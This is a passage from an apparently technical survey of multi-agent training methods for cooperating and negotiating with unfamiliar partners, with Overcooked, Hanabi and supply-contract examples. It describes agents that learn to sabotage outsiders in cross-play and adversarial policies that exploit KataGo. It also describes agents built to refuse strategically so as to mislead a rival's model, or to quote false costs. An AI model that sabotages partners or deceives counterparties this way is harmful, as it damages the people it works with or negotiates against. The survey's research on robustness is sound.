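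Unlike the participants in an online experiment, the supplier's developer also has an interest in the result. If it learns that the retailer estimates $\lambda$ from past negotiations, it can make its agent refuse hard offers on small contracts more often than profit alone would justify. The retailer's fitted model will then have a lower precision and predict more refusals on large contracts too. If the predicted share of pliant sellers falls below two thirds, the retailer's buyer will switch to even offers, and the supplier will gain many times what it lost on the small contracts.

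## Generating artificial partners and opponents for training

A retailer that can't reliably predict how a supplier's agent will behave can prepare its own agent for many kinds of supplier. The developer generates a varied population of artificial partners or opponents, trains one agent with all of them, and then tests that agent with others that it didn't meet in training. In the simplest form of training, the agent maximises its average return over the population, with every member weighted equally.

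Suppose the buyer in the simplified supply contract may make a second offer after a refusal, without penalty. A buyer that trains only with pliant sellers will claim 900 dollars and never learn what to do after a refusal. If the population also contains firm sellers, the buyer does best by claiming 900 first and 600 if refused, which earns 900 from a pliant seller and 600 from a firm one. Training with the mixed population rewards the buyer for adapting, but only to the kinds of seller in that population. Methods that train an agent this way differ mainly in how they produce the population, and self-play is the simplest.

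### Why self-play produces brittle partners

Self-play has produced programs that beat expert Go players without training against humans. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, suggest that this works because the game is competitive. In one of their examples, an agent plans for the worst its opponent can do and expects 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In a matching cooperative example, the agent expects its partner to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1.

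Agents that train together can also settle on conventions that make no sense to outsiders. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, one group of agents came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

To measure the problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Their version has become a standard test of cooperation. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery earns them 20 points. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or handle whatever is in front of it. The kitchen comes in five layouts. In Coordination Ring, the cooks collide unless they walk around a loop in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook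 can finish a soup alone.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between people for each layout and trained a network to imitate the players, a method called behaviour cloning. They trained a second imitator on separate recordings to stand in for a human in the tests. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the simulated human, they struggled to score even as well as the first imitator did. An agent trained with the first imitator as its partner did much better. Agents that learned together in a small population had the same weakness as the self-play agents.

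Sixty people then played, each with a single agent. The agent trained with the imitator beat the self-play methods in three layouts and did about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In one layout, for example, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited for its soup while the human filled the other.

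The imitator may have helped because it acts more randomly than a self-play agent, rather than because it resembles people. This randomness exposes its training partner to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely but did not rule it out. If it is right, a developer could get much of the benefit from varied artificial partners, without any human data.

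### Adding best responses to an equilibrium mixture

Game theory offers a systematic way to enlarge a population. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call their method policy-space response oracles. It repeats three steps:

1. Let all the policies found so far play one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
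2. Treat the table as a small game and calculate a mixture of policies for each side, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture and add it to the population.

If a rock-paper-scissors population starts with only rock, the best response is paper. Once paper is added, the equilibrium is all paper because paper beats rock, and the next best response is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can improve on it. If each best response is exact, the procedure always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player games, but it may have to add every possible strategy first, as it does here. Using reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses makes the procedure practical for games too large to solve exactly.

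Lanctot and colleagues warn that responding only to equilibrium mixtures can overfit to one equilibrium when the game is not zero-sum. In the supply contract, once the calculation reaches the equilibrium where the buyer bargains hard and the seller gives in, the next round of training produces the same two policies, so the buyer never trains against a firm seller.

To reduce overfitting, the method keeps a minimum probability on every policy in the population, including those that the equilibrium would drop. This doesn't help in this contract, because a firm seller never earns more than a pliant one within a single contract. Training for profit therefore gives no reason to produce a firm seller, whatever the mixture of policies. To find one, the developer would have to model the whole series of contracts over which firmness is profitable, or add the policy by hand.

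The payoff table also takes a lot of computing resources, because with $K$ policies for each of $n$ players it covers $K^n$ combinations. Ten policies each make 100 combinations for two players and 100,000 for five. Lanctot and colleagues therefore offer a version without the table, in which a fixed number of levels train in parallel and each level responds to a mixture of policies up to its own level. This version is modelled on the cognitive hierarchy, which was meant to predict people, but its goal is to train general policies.

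### Partners of varied skill

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fictitious Co-Play, a method that doesn't calculate an equilibrium. It first trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting values. Because these agents never train together, they can settle on different conventions, such as passing on the left or on the right. The method keeps three versions of each agent: the untrained one, one from the point where it earned half its final score, and the finished one. A new agent then trains with all 96 versions and has to adapt to them, because they no longer learn.

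The unfinished versions mattered most. When the new agent played with a network that imitated human players, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the unfinished versions were left out of training. With untrained partners, leaving out the unfinished versions cut the average from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the design of the training partners' networks added nothing as long as the unfinished versions were included. Increasing the training population from 4 agents to 32 raised the average from 8.4 deliveries to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised the average only to 10.8.

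Strouse and colleagues also recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with agents from different training methods. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than those with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with an imitator of human play. Participants also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the agent trained with the imitator. Training with varied partners thus worked better than training with human-like ones, which supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. However, the imitator was at some disadvantage because it had learned from 12,000 time steps of human play per layout, a third fewer than Carroll and colleagues had collected.

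The method assumes that the partner wants what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more steps to make than onion soup, so all the self-play partners make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts to cook with tomatoes, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils the soup. A retailer's buyer could be just as unprepared for a supplier's agent with private instructions to clear old stock, because a population of sellers trained only for profit on the contract would contain nothing like it.

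### Why adversarial partners sabotage cooperative games

Agents trained from different random starting values can still learn the same convention. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Populations of four self-play agents chose an average of 2.8 different landmarks, and in one of five runs all four agents chose the same one.

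Adversarial diversity tries to force policies to differ by rewarding each pair for a high score in self-play and penalising a high score in cross-play with the other pairs. In a cooperative game, this creates an incentive to fail on purpose in cross-play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, by Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, illustrates this problem using a small game in which both players receive the payoff shown.

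| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Without column D, the two best pairs are (A, C) and (B, E). Each scores 1 in self-play, and swapping partners gives 0. If column D is available, the first pair can switch to (A, D). This lowers its self-play score by 0.1, but its column player now scores −1 with B. With the cross-play weight of 0.25 used in the researchers' experiments, the switch raises the total objective from 2 to 2.15. D is worse than C whatever the row player does, so the pair has become "diverse" only by sabotaging outsiders.

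An earlier method, CoMeDi, tries to prevent this by changing partners during a game. A new policy starts with an existing partner, then from a random moment plays both sides and earns a reward for what follows. If it damaged the game before the switch, it earns less afterwards. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced the method and tested it with people in Coordination Ring, where it was the only method to beat the average score that participants achieved with an expert human partner.

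Lauffer and colleagues found that sabotage persists despite this safeguard. In an Overcooked layout called Cramped Room, CoMeDi's policies scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. They stood in front of the plate dispenser so that an unfamiliar partner could not serve anything. The safeguard can't work in the small game above, which has only one move and therefore no later stage in which to penalize sabotage. CoMeDi's success with people suggests that some sabotage in the population doesn't ruin the final agent, but training time spent with a partner that blocks the plates is largely wasted.

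### Rational Policy Gradient

Lauffer and colleagues keep the adversarial objective and restrict which policies may pursue it. An adversary $\sigma$ that wants to lower the return of a victim $\pi$ must solve

$$\min_{\sigma}\; U_{\text{victim}}(\pi, \sigma) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sigma \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi',$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. In words, the adversary's policy must be the best thing to do with at least one possible partner, though not necessarily with the victim. Column D in the table fails this condition, because C is better with either row.

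In their main example, the victim chooses between rows A and B. Both players lose a point whenever the adversary picks column E. An unrestricted adversary always picks E, and the victim learns nothing because both rows score the same against it. The constraint rules out E. If the victim always plays A, the adversary now plays D, which is the best response to B. The victim can learn from this, because playing B more often would raise its score. Training settles when the victim plays A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 with any partner that meets the constraint.

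In the supply contract, the constraint excludes the seller that refuses every offer, because refusing everything is not a best response to either the hard or the even buyer. It permits the firm seller, which is a best response to a buyer that always makes even offers. The pliant seller is also a best response to that buyer, so learning may produce either one.

Checking directly whether a policy is a best response to anything would be too difficult in a large game. The algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient, therefore gives the adversary a special training partner, its manipulator. The adversary learns only to earn as much as possible with the manipulator, which keeps it close to a best response. The manipulator learns to play in such a way that the adversary's habits will later hurt the victim. If $\theta$ stands for the adversary's parameters and $\phi$ for the manipulator's, one round of learning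 is

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta} U_{\text{adversary}}(\theta, \phi), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \beta\,\nabla_{\phi} U_{\text{victim}}(\pi, \theta'),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The second gradient passes through the first update, so it measures how a change in the manipulator's play alters what the adversary learns. Such influence on another agent's learning is known as opponent shaping. When training ends, the developer discards the manipulators.

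A manipulator could cheat by training its agent in situations so strange that the agent behaves senselessly elsewhere. Partner-play regularisation makes this harder by giving the agent a small amount of practice with later partners. Lauffer and colleagues found that a weight of 0.05 to 0.1 on this practice was best for discovering different policies, and 0.1 to 0.2 was best for making them robust. With too much weight, the manipulator loses its influence.

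In Cramped Room, adversarial diversity with the constraint scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play, while without the constraint it scored 240 in self-play but only 1.25 in cross-play. The high cross-play score means that this kitchen has few incompatible strategies, and that most of the apparent diversity in the other populations was sabotage. In Forced Coordination, two groups of self-play agents that differed only in how strongly training encouraged random actions could not work together at all, while agents from the constrained method did almost perfectly with nearly every partner.

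The algorithm also finds weaknesses in trained agents. A self-play agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself in Cramped Room scored 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent relied on the two cooks passing each other clockwise, but the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise.

Lauffer and colleagues measured resistance to such attacks in a game where two players collect red and green coins without seeing each other. They score a point if they then present coins of the same colour. One attack simply lowers the victim's score. The other searches for a partner with which the victim does badly but another agent does well, so that the failure is clearly the victim's. The table compares four ways of training the victim.

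| Victim's training | Score at end of training | Under score-lowering attack | Under comparative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Constrained adversarial diversity | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Constrained score-lowering adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Constrained comparative adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

A developer who had tried only the first attack would have judged the self-play and adversarial diversity agents the safest of the four. Lauffer and colleagues note that this attack finds weaknesses inconsistently. The agent that did best under the comparative attack had trained against the same kind of adversary, so it may be less secure against a new kind.

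The constraint offers less protection in mixed-interest games. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other. A driver who swerves loses a little, but both lose a lot if they crash. An adversary that always drives straight satisfies the constraint, because driving straight is the best response to someone who swerves. In the experiment, the victim therefore learned to always swerve. A retailer that trained its buyer this way could end up with an agent that never lets a negotiation break down but gives in to everyone.

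All these tests paired artificial agents trained by the same research group. The constrained form of adversarial diversity took about six times as long as self-play, and nobody has proved that the algorithm always reaches policies that satisfy the constraint.

### Drawing partners from a generative model

Separate agents cover only scattered points in the range of possible behaviour, however a developer makes them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, fill in the space between these points with GAMMA, a method that trains a network called a variational autoencoder on recorded games. One half of the network compresses a player's behaviour in a game into a short list of numbers, $z$, which may reflect the player's style, skill or speed. The other half predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the player's history in the game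 so far.

Training also pushes the values of $z$ towards a standard bell-shaped distribution $p(z)$. The developer can then draw a new $z$ at random and let the second half of the network play as a partner $\mu_z$ that may never have existed. The agent in training meets a fresh partner in every game and learns to maximise its average return,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\big[\,U(\pi, \mu_z)\,\big].$$

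The recordings can come from people, artificial agents or both. If only a few human games are available, GAMMA calculates the values of $z$ for those games and generates most new partners from nearby values.

Liang and colleagues tested GAMMA in Overcooked with real people. They used the populations from Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and maximum entropy population-based training, which rewards partners for acting differently from one another. Agents trained on GAMMA's versions of these populations did consistently better than agents trained on the originals. GAMMA also improved results when the recordings came from people. Contrary to Strouse and colleagues, they found that human data worked better than artificial populations, especially in a new, more complicated kitchen. Variety alone may therefore be enough in a simple kitchen, where most sensible strategies turn up by chance, but not in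 one with many more strategies to cover.

For the retailer, the records would be past negotiations. GAMMA could blend a seller that accepts a quarter of the profit with one that insists on half to produce sellers in between. But it has no basis for producing a seller whose tactics are unlike any in the records, and another company's new agent may be such a seller.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) also tested its agents on people. Seventy-three participants played two Overcooked layouts with agents from six training methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. The paper reports that agents trained with its method, which varies the kitchens as well as the partners, coordinated with people better than those from the earlier methods.

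### Partners written as programs

PopGen, the method of Teiletche and colleagues, uses a large language model's general knowledge to create varied players and needs no recorded games. The model reads a description of the game and proposes many more kinds of player than necessary, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot. It then selects the most realistic, relevant and specific proposals and turns each into a short program that plays the game. A second model reviews test games and judges whether the program behaves as described. If it doesn't, a third model passes on advice for a rewrite, and the process repeats until the program is good enough or the attempts run out.

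The final agent trains with these programs, playing more games with the ones it does badly with. With four partners, the hardest comes up in 40 percent of games and the easiest in 10 percent. This corrects a weakness of using the plain average score over the population, which an agent can raise by doing very well with easy partners and ignoring a difficult one.

Teiletche and colleagues compared PopGen with four other populations in four games: Overcooked, the landmark game, a food-collecting game, and a hunt in which catching the larger prey requires both players. They tested each agent with four hand-written partner programs per game, which the language models had not seen. The table gives average scores over five training runs, along with each agent's Overcooked score with the test partner it handled worst.

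| Training population | Landmarks | Food | Hunt | Overcooked | Overcooked, worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.70 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 120.9 | 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 86.3 | 11.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.45 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 33.8 | 2.3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 40.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-play agents | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 63.4 | 0.0 |

PopGen has the highest average everywhere, but its lead over CoMeDi in the landmark game and in Overcooked is smaller than the variation between runs. Most of its Overcooked score comes from playing with one partner that fills the pot and starts it cooking. PopGen earned 341 points with that partner, while CoMeDi earned 81. CoMeDi scored at least twice as many points as PopGen with the two partners that only serve soup.

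The comparison in Overcooked also puts the older methods at a disadvantage. Serving made up zero percent of the recorded actions of the 20 self-play agents behind two of these populations, so those agents were far from fully trained. Strouse and colleagues had used 32 agents, each trained for a billion time steps, while the Fictitious Co-Play population here came from four agents. The test partners, like PopGen's own training partners, are simple programs with a fixed role. No people took part, and Teiletche and colleagues say that a human study is still necessary.

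The internal comparisons are more convincing because each changes one thing at a time. When the population had only one or two different PopGen partners, every trained agent failed completely with at least one test partner. The worst-case score rose clearly once there were three or more. Programs also worked better as partners than networks trained on a reward written by the language model. The programs matched their descriptions in 66 percent of test games, compared with 43 percent for the networks, and agents trained with the programs scored higher in all four games.

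A retailer could use the same procedure to write sellers that concede only near the deadline or that quote false costs. Best-response training may never produce firm sellers, but the language model could write them because its training text describes hard bargaining, so it doesn't need to discover it by maximising profit. The population would still contain only tactics that the model proposes and can express in code.

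### Weaknesses that populations miss

All these methods choose their partners before the agent is finished. An opponent that can play the finished agent many times can search for strategies that the population left out. In the best-known example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. KataGo had learned from an enormous number of games against itself. The adversary won almost all its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. It steered play into positions that KataGo misjudged and that competent players would rarely create. People could learn the same strategy and beat KataGo without help from a computer.

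Self-play only improves an agent against the opponents it produces, and a policy can be very strong against all of them while remaining highly exploitable. This is true even in Go, a zero-sum game, where self-play should work best. Tseng and colleagues later tested several defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), including repeated training against new adversaries and switching to a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program.

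The supplier's developer can do the same to the retailer if it gets to negotiate with a fixed version of the buyer thousands of times. Its agent only has to find the buyer's mistakes and need not bargain well in general. Adding each discovered attack to the population helps against that attack, and the retailer can slow the search by limiting how often outsiders may negotiate with the same version.

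## Widening the situations seen in training

An agent can fail in unusual positions, as KataGo did. Training with varied partners covers some of these positions, because partners with odd habits create odd situations. A developer can also vary the situations directly, which widens the distribution $\rho$ of situations in the training objective and can leave the distribution $D$ of other agents unchanged.

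Most research on this approach concerns zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an unseen partner without further training. The players in these studies share a single payoff. The supply contract is a harder case because the buyer and seller have conflicting interests over the price.

### Relabelling equivalent actions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game for two strangers to explain the problem. Each player picks one of ten levers without talking to the other. Nine levers look alike, and the players earn 1 point if they both pick the same one. The tenth looks different and is worth 0.9 points if they both pick it. If the players pick different levers, they get nothing.

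Self-play settles on one of the nine ordinary levers, because matching on one gives a reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for the distinct lever. But two agents trained separately have no reason to settle on the same ordinary lever. They match with probability 1/9 and get an average reward of 0.11, whereas two agents that both pick the distinct lever always get 0.9.

Other-Play changes self-play so that it finds the distinct lever. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabelling of situations and actions that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the ordinary levers. If $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries, and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the policies for the two players, training maximises

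$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[\,U(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\,\big].$$

In practice, each copy of the agent plays every training game under its own random relabelling. A copy that always pulls lever 3 then meets a partner whose lever 3 may be any of the nine, so it earns only 0.11 on average. Relabelling never changes the distinct lever. Hartford and colleagues also relabelled actions when they shuffled payoff tables, but Other-Play gives the two players different labels within the same game.

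Hu and colleagues also tried level-k reasoning, cognitive hierarchies and training populations, but none of these produced agents that cooperated well in cross-play. The lever game suggests why. A level-1 agent that expects its partner to pick any of the ten levers at random chooses an ordinary lever, because it expects 0.1 from an ordinary lever and 0.09 from the distinct one. An agent trained with self-play partners spread evenly over the ordinary levers also chooses an ordinary lever, because it expects 0.11 from each of those and nothing from the distinct one.

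The main test was Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards. A team scores up to 25 points by playing cards of five colours in the right order, and players can spend hints to tell each other the colour or rank of cards. The colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict which of its cards were playable.

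| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with the agents' own partners did not reveal the problem. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on facts about the cards instead of private codes.

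Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In comparisons using the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 cases and worse in 3.

Relabelling removes only conventions that depend on the labels. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are shuffled. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) also showed that Other-Play doesn't reliably break ties between equally good but incompatible policies. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.9 at once and another gives 0.4 now and 0.5 a moment later. No relabelling turns one into the other, so two Other-Play agents can settle on different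 levers and get no reward. Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the resulting method is optimal for their formal version of the problem, but they conclude that this version misses the original aim of avoiding arbitrary tie-breaking.

Other-Play also assumes that all developers use it. Hu and colleagues ask which learning method independent designers should agree on, but a retailer and its supplier may never have agreed on one. Relabelling also can't help the retailer choose between the two equilibria of the supply contract, which aren't interchangeable because they split the profit differently. The retailer could still shuffle product codes and the order of contract terms during training, so that its buyer can't use them as private signals.

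### Beliefs about hidden information

Conventions also affect how an agent interprets what its partner has done. Let $h$ stand for the facts that the agent can't see, $a$ for the partner's action and $\sigma$ for the policy that the agent assumes its partner follows. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(h)\,\sigma(a \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,\sigma(a \mid h')}.$$

Suppose a Hanabi player learns from a hint that its newest card is red, and 30 percent of such cards are playable. If its training partner gave this hint for 90 percent of playable red cards and 10 percent of the others, the chance that the card is playable rises to 79 percent. If a new partner gives the hint equally often for playable and unplayable red cards, the chance stays at 30 percent. A player that assumes the new partner hints like its training partner will therefore play many cards it should have kept.

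Off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, prevents such codes from forming. At every step, the agent interprets the history of the game as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had produced it. In the first round of training, $\pi_0$ acts at random, so the term $\sigma$ cancels out of the formula and the agent learns from a hint only what it literally reveals. This round produces a policy $\pi_1$, which replaces $\pi_0$ in the second round, and so on. Each level can develop conventions, but they follow from sensible play at the level below rather than from chance, so separate training runs tend to arrive at the same ones.

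Hanabi has too many possible hands to calculate their probabilities exactly, so a neural network called the belief model guesses the hidden cards. The agent then simulates its own move and its partner's reply with the guessed cards, and learns from the result. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) identifies a distribution shift in this procedure. The first belief model learns from games between random players, who score almost nothing, but has to interpret games played by $\pi_1$, which scores about 20 points.

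Off-team belief learning addresses this by letting a different policy produce the histories. For the first belief model, half of the training games come from $\pi_1$, but the model must still learn what the hidden cards would be if random players had made those moves. At each step, the procedure therefore draws a hidden hand from the belief model as trained so far, advances that imagined game by one move of the random policy, and uses the outcome as the next training example.

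Cui and colleagues tested this in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives instead of three. They also removed a check that normally rejects impossible guesses, such as guessing that a card is blue after a hint has identified it as red. The ordinary belief model then produced a possible hand in only 83 percent of steps, compared with more than 99.5 percent for the off-team model. Cross-play scores at the first level rose from 16.71 to 21.15. With the check in place, the gain at that level was less than one point.

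A second method, off-team off-belief learning, applies the same idea to the policy by training it on games with partners from neighbouring levels. In standard Hanabi, the ordinary method's cross-play score peaked at 24.10 at the third level and fell to 23.99 at the fifth. The off-team version reached 24.24, or 24.30 when the belief model also trained on the wider set of games.

Scores were much lower with partners from outside the method. The ordinary agent scored 16.19 with a network that imitated human players and 14.47 with an agent that followed different conventions. Adding 3,200 recorded games by each partner raised these scores to 16.64 and 15.66, small gains relative to the statistical error. The trained agent did cause the loss of the last life 29 and 25 percent less often, respectively. Agents can thus agree almost perfectly with others produced by the same method and still cooperate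 poorly with other partners.

### Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions

When two agents fail to cooperate, they may have incompatible conventions, or one may have led the other into a state it never saw in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates these two explanations, starting with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can work out the answer whichever button Alice presses, so the players don't need to agree on a convention.

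Agents from ten self-play runs did well with their own partners and failed with partners from the other runs. Each Alice, the agent that presses the buttons, had come to favour certain ones, so her partner Bob had never learned about the bulbs for the rest. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

Gessler and colleagues suspected the same thing was happening in Overcooked. They let ten agents play in every pairing and saved every tenth state of these games. Each agent then continued its self-play from randomly chosen saved states. The researchers repeated this process ten times. The agents never trained with each other, so they couldn't develop shared conventions. Total training time was the same as for ordinary self-play. The table gives average scores with an agent's own training partner and with the other nine agents.

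| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, others | Augmented, own partner | Augmented, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

State augmentation alone more than doubled the cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit and almost closed the gap in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar states and that the game is a poor test of coordination. This is a fair conclusion for Forced Coordination, but in Coordination Ring the gap fell only from 118 points to 71, so incompatible habits, such as walking around the loop in opposite directions, may still matter.

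The result also suggests another reason why partners of varied skill worked so well for Strouse and colleagues. A half-trained cook leaves onions and plates in odd places, so its partner practises in states that a skilled cook would never produce.

The saved states came from games between the same ten agents that later met in the test, an advantage that a developer would lack. A retailer without access to the supplier's agent would have to guess which states that agent will create. High cross-play scores also don't guarantee that an agent can handle others. In the simple kitchen called Cramped Room, self-play agents scored 257 with agents they hadn't trained with, although Lauffer and colleagues' adversary had made such an agent fail there. Gessler and colleagues also tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. When a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room,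 these agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

OvercookedV2 is a version of the game that requires more than familiarity with the states. Each cook sees only its surroundings, several recipes are possible, and only one cook can see which dish to make. The cooks lose points for wrong deliveries. In the Grounded kitchens, the informed cook can give up points to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. In the Test-Time kitchens, the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct. In the Demo kitchens, the informed cook can show its partner which dish to make only by starting to cook it.

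Self-play agents scored at least 145 with their own partners in all of these kitchens. Average cross-play scores were far lower for every method:

| Kitchen | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
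| Demo, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

State augmentation helped most in the simple Demo kitchen, where an onion in the pot is evidence of the recipe regardless of the partner's conventions. It helped little where the cooks had to interpret a signal. Self-play agents had learned to put a certain ingredient on the counter as a code, and partners who didn't know the code stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Fictitious Co-Play had the best average in four kitchens, though it used a fairly small population and did poorly in the Demo kitchens.

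The retailer could apply state augmentation by starting simulated negotiations in the middle, for example after three refusals or a withdrawn offer. Its buyer would learn to continue sensibly from such points. But it would not learn whether this supplier's "final offer" is really final, however many starting points it trained on.

### Training in many environments

State augmentation keeps the kitchen fixed. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, instead train one agent by self-play in a constantly changing kitchen. Their generator takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, rotates them at random, and places the pots, onions, plates and serving areas so that the cooks can still make soup. It can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. They left the five standard layouts out of training.

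An agent trained in a single kitchen can memorise a sequence, such as walking to the third square and picking something up. Moving the objects in every game is meant to make the agent learn what the task requires. A private convention such as "I go up, you go down" should also stop being useful when the goals may be anywhere.

For example, in one small game, two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. Self-play agents trained with fixed squares often failed with partners they hadn't trained with, because each had its own habit about who goes to which square. An agent trained with random positions scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on the fixed version, which it had never seen. A perfectly adaptable player would score 0.955.

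In Overcooked, all methods trained for three billion steps. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T both scored zero on 100 new kitchens. E3T is a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and learns to predict its actions. Both methods had trained in a single kitchen, so this result provides little evidence about the value of varied partners. The standard layouts provide a better comparison because the other methods had trained on them and the cross-environment agent had not. It still had the highest average cross-play score of the methods without extra training. Further practice in one layout raised its score there but made it worse in new kitchens.

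Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two layouts. Teams with the cross-environment agent scored more than teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent but less than teams with E3T. Participants still rated the cross-environment agent the most enjoyable and least frustrating partner, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of the way is a norm that works in every kitchen. It may lower the team's score when the human is following a poor plan.

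Varied environments do not always prevent private conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* uses a foraging game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained only by cross-environment self-play coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. The paper also introduces Cross-Environment Co-Play, which widens both $\rho$ and $D$. It works like Fictitious Co-Play, except that both the partners and the new agent train across many environments. When both the goal positions and the partners were new, its agent earned about twice as much as the self-play agent.

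Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety without much success. The newer method adds an exercise in which the agent predicts the next state of the game. Let $z$ be the network's summary of the game so far and $a$ the agent's own action. The exercise minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z, a).$$

The next state also depends on the partner's action, so predicting it well requires information about the partner. Performance fell clearly when the researchers removed this exercise. They could also read the partner's approximate skill from $z$, and the agent acted on it. In one situation, the agent dropped its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but carried it to a fuller pot if the partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup would get cooked.

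In the test with 73 people, the combined method outscored Jha and colleagues' agent and the older agents. The test left out E3T, which had also outscored Jha and colleagues' agent when playing with people, so the test does not show whether the combined method would beat E3T. The cooks could see the whole kitchen and wanted the same dish. Gessler and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar states cause most failures under these conditions, so varied kitchens should help more here than in games that depend on private signals.

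A retailer could generate contracts in a similar way, varying costs, quantities, deadlines and the number of competing suppliers. Self-play on these contracts could still produce a buyer that always expects the seller to give in, because in a mixed-interest game the two copies of the AI can settle on the same split in every contract.

### Partners out of sight

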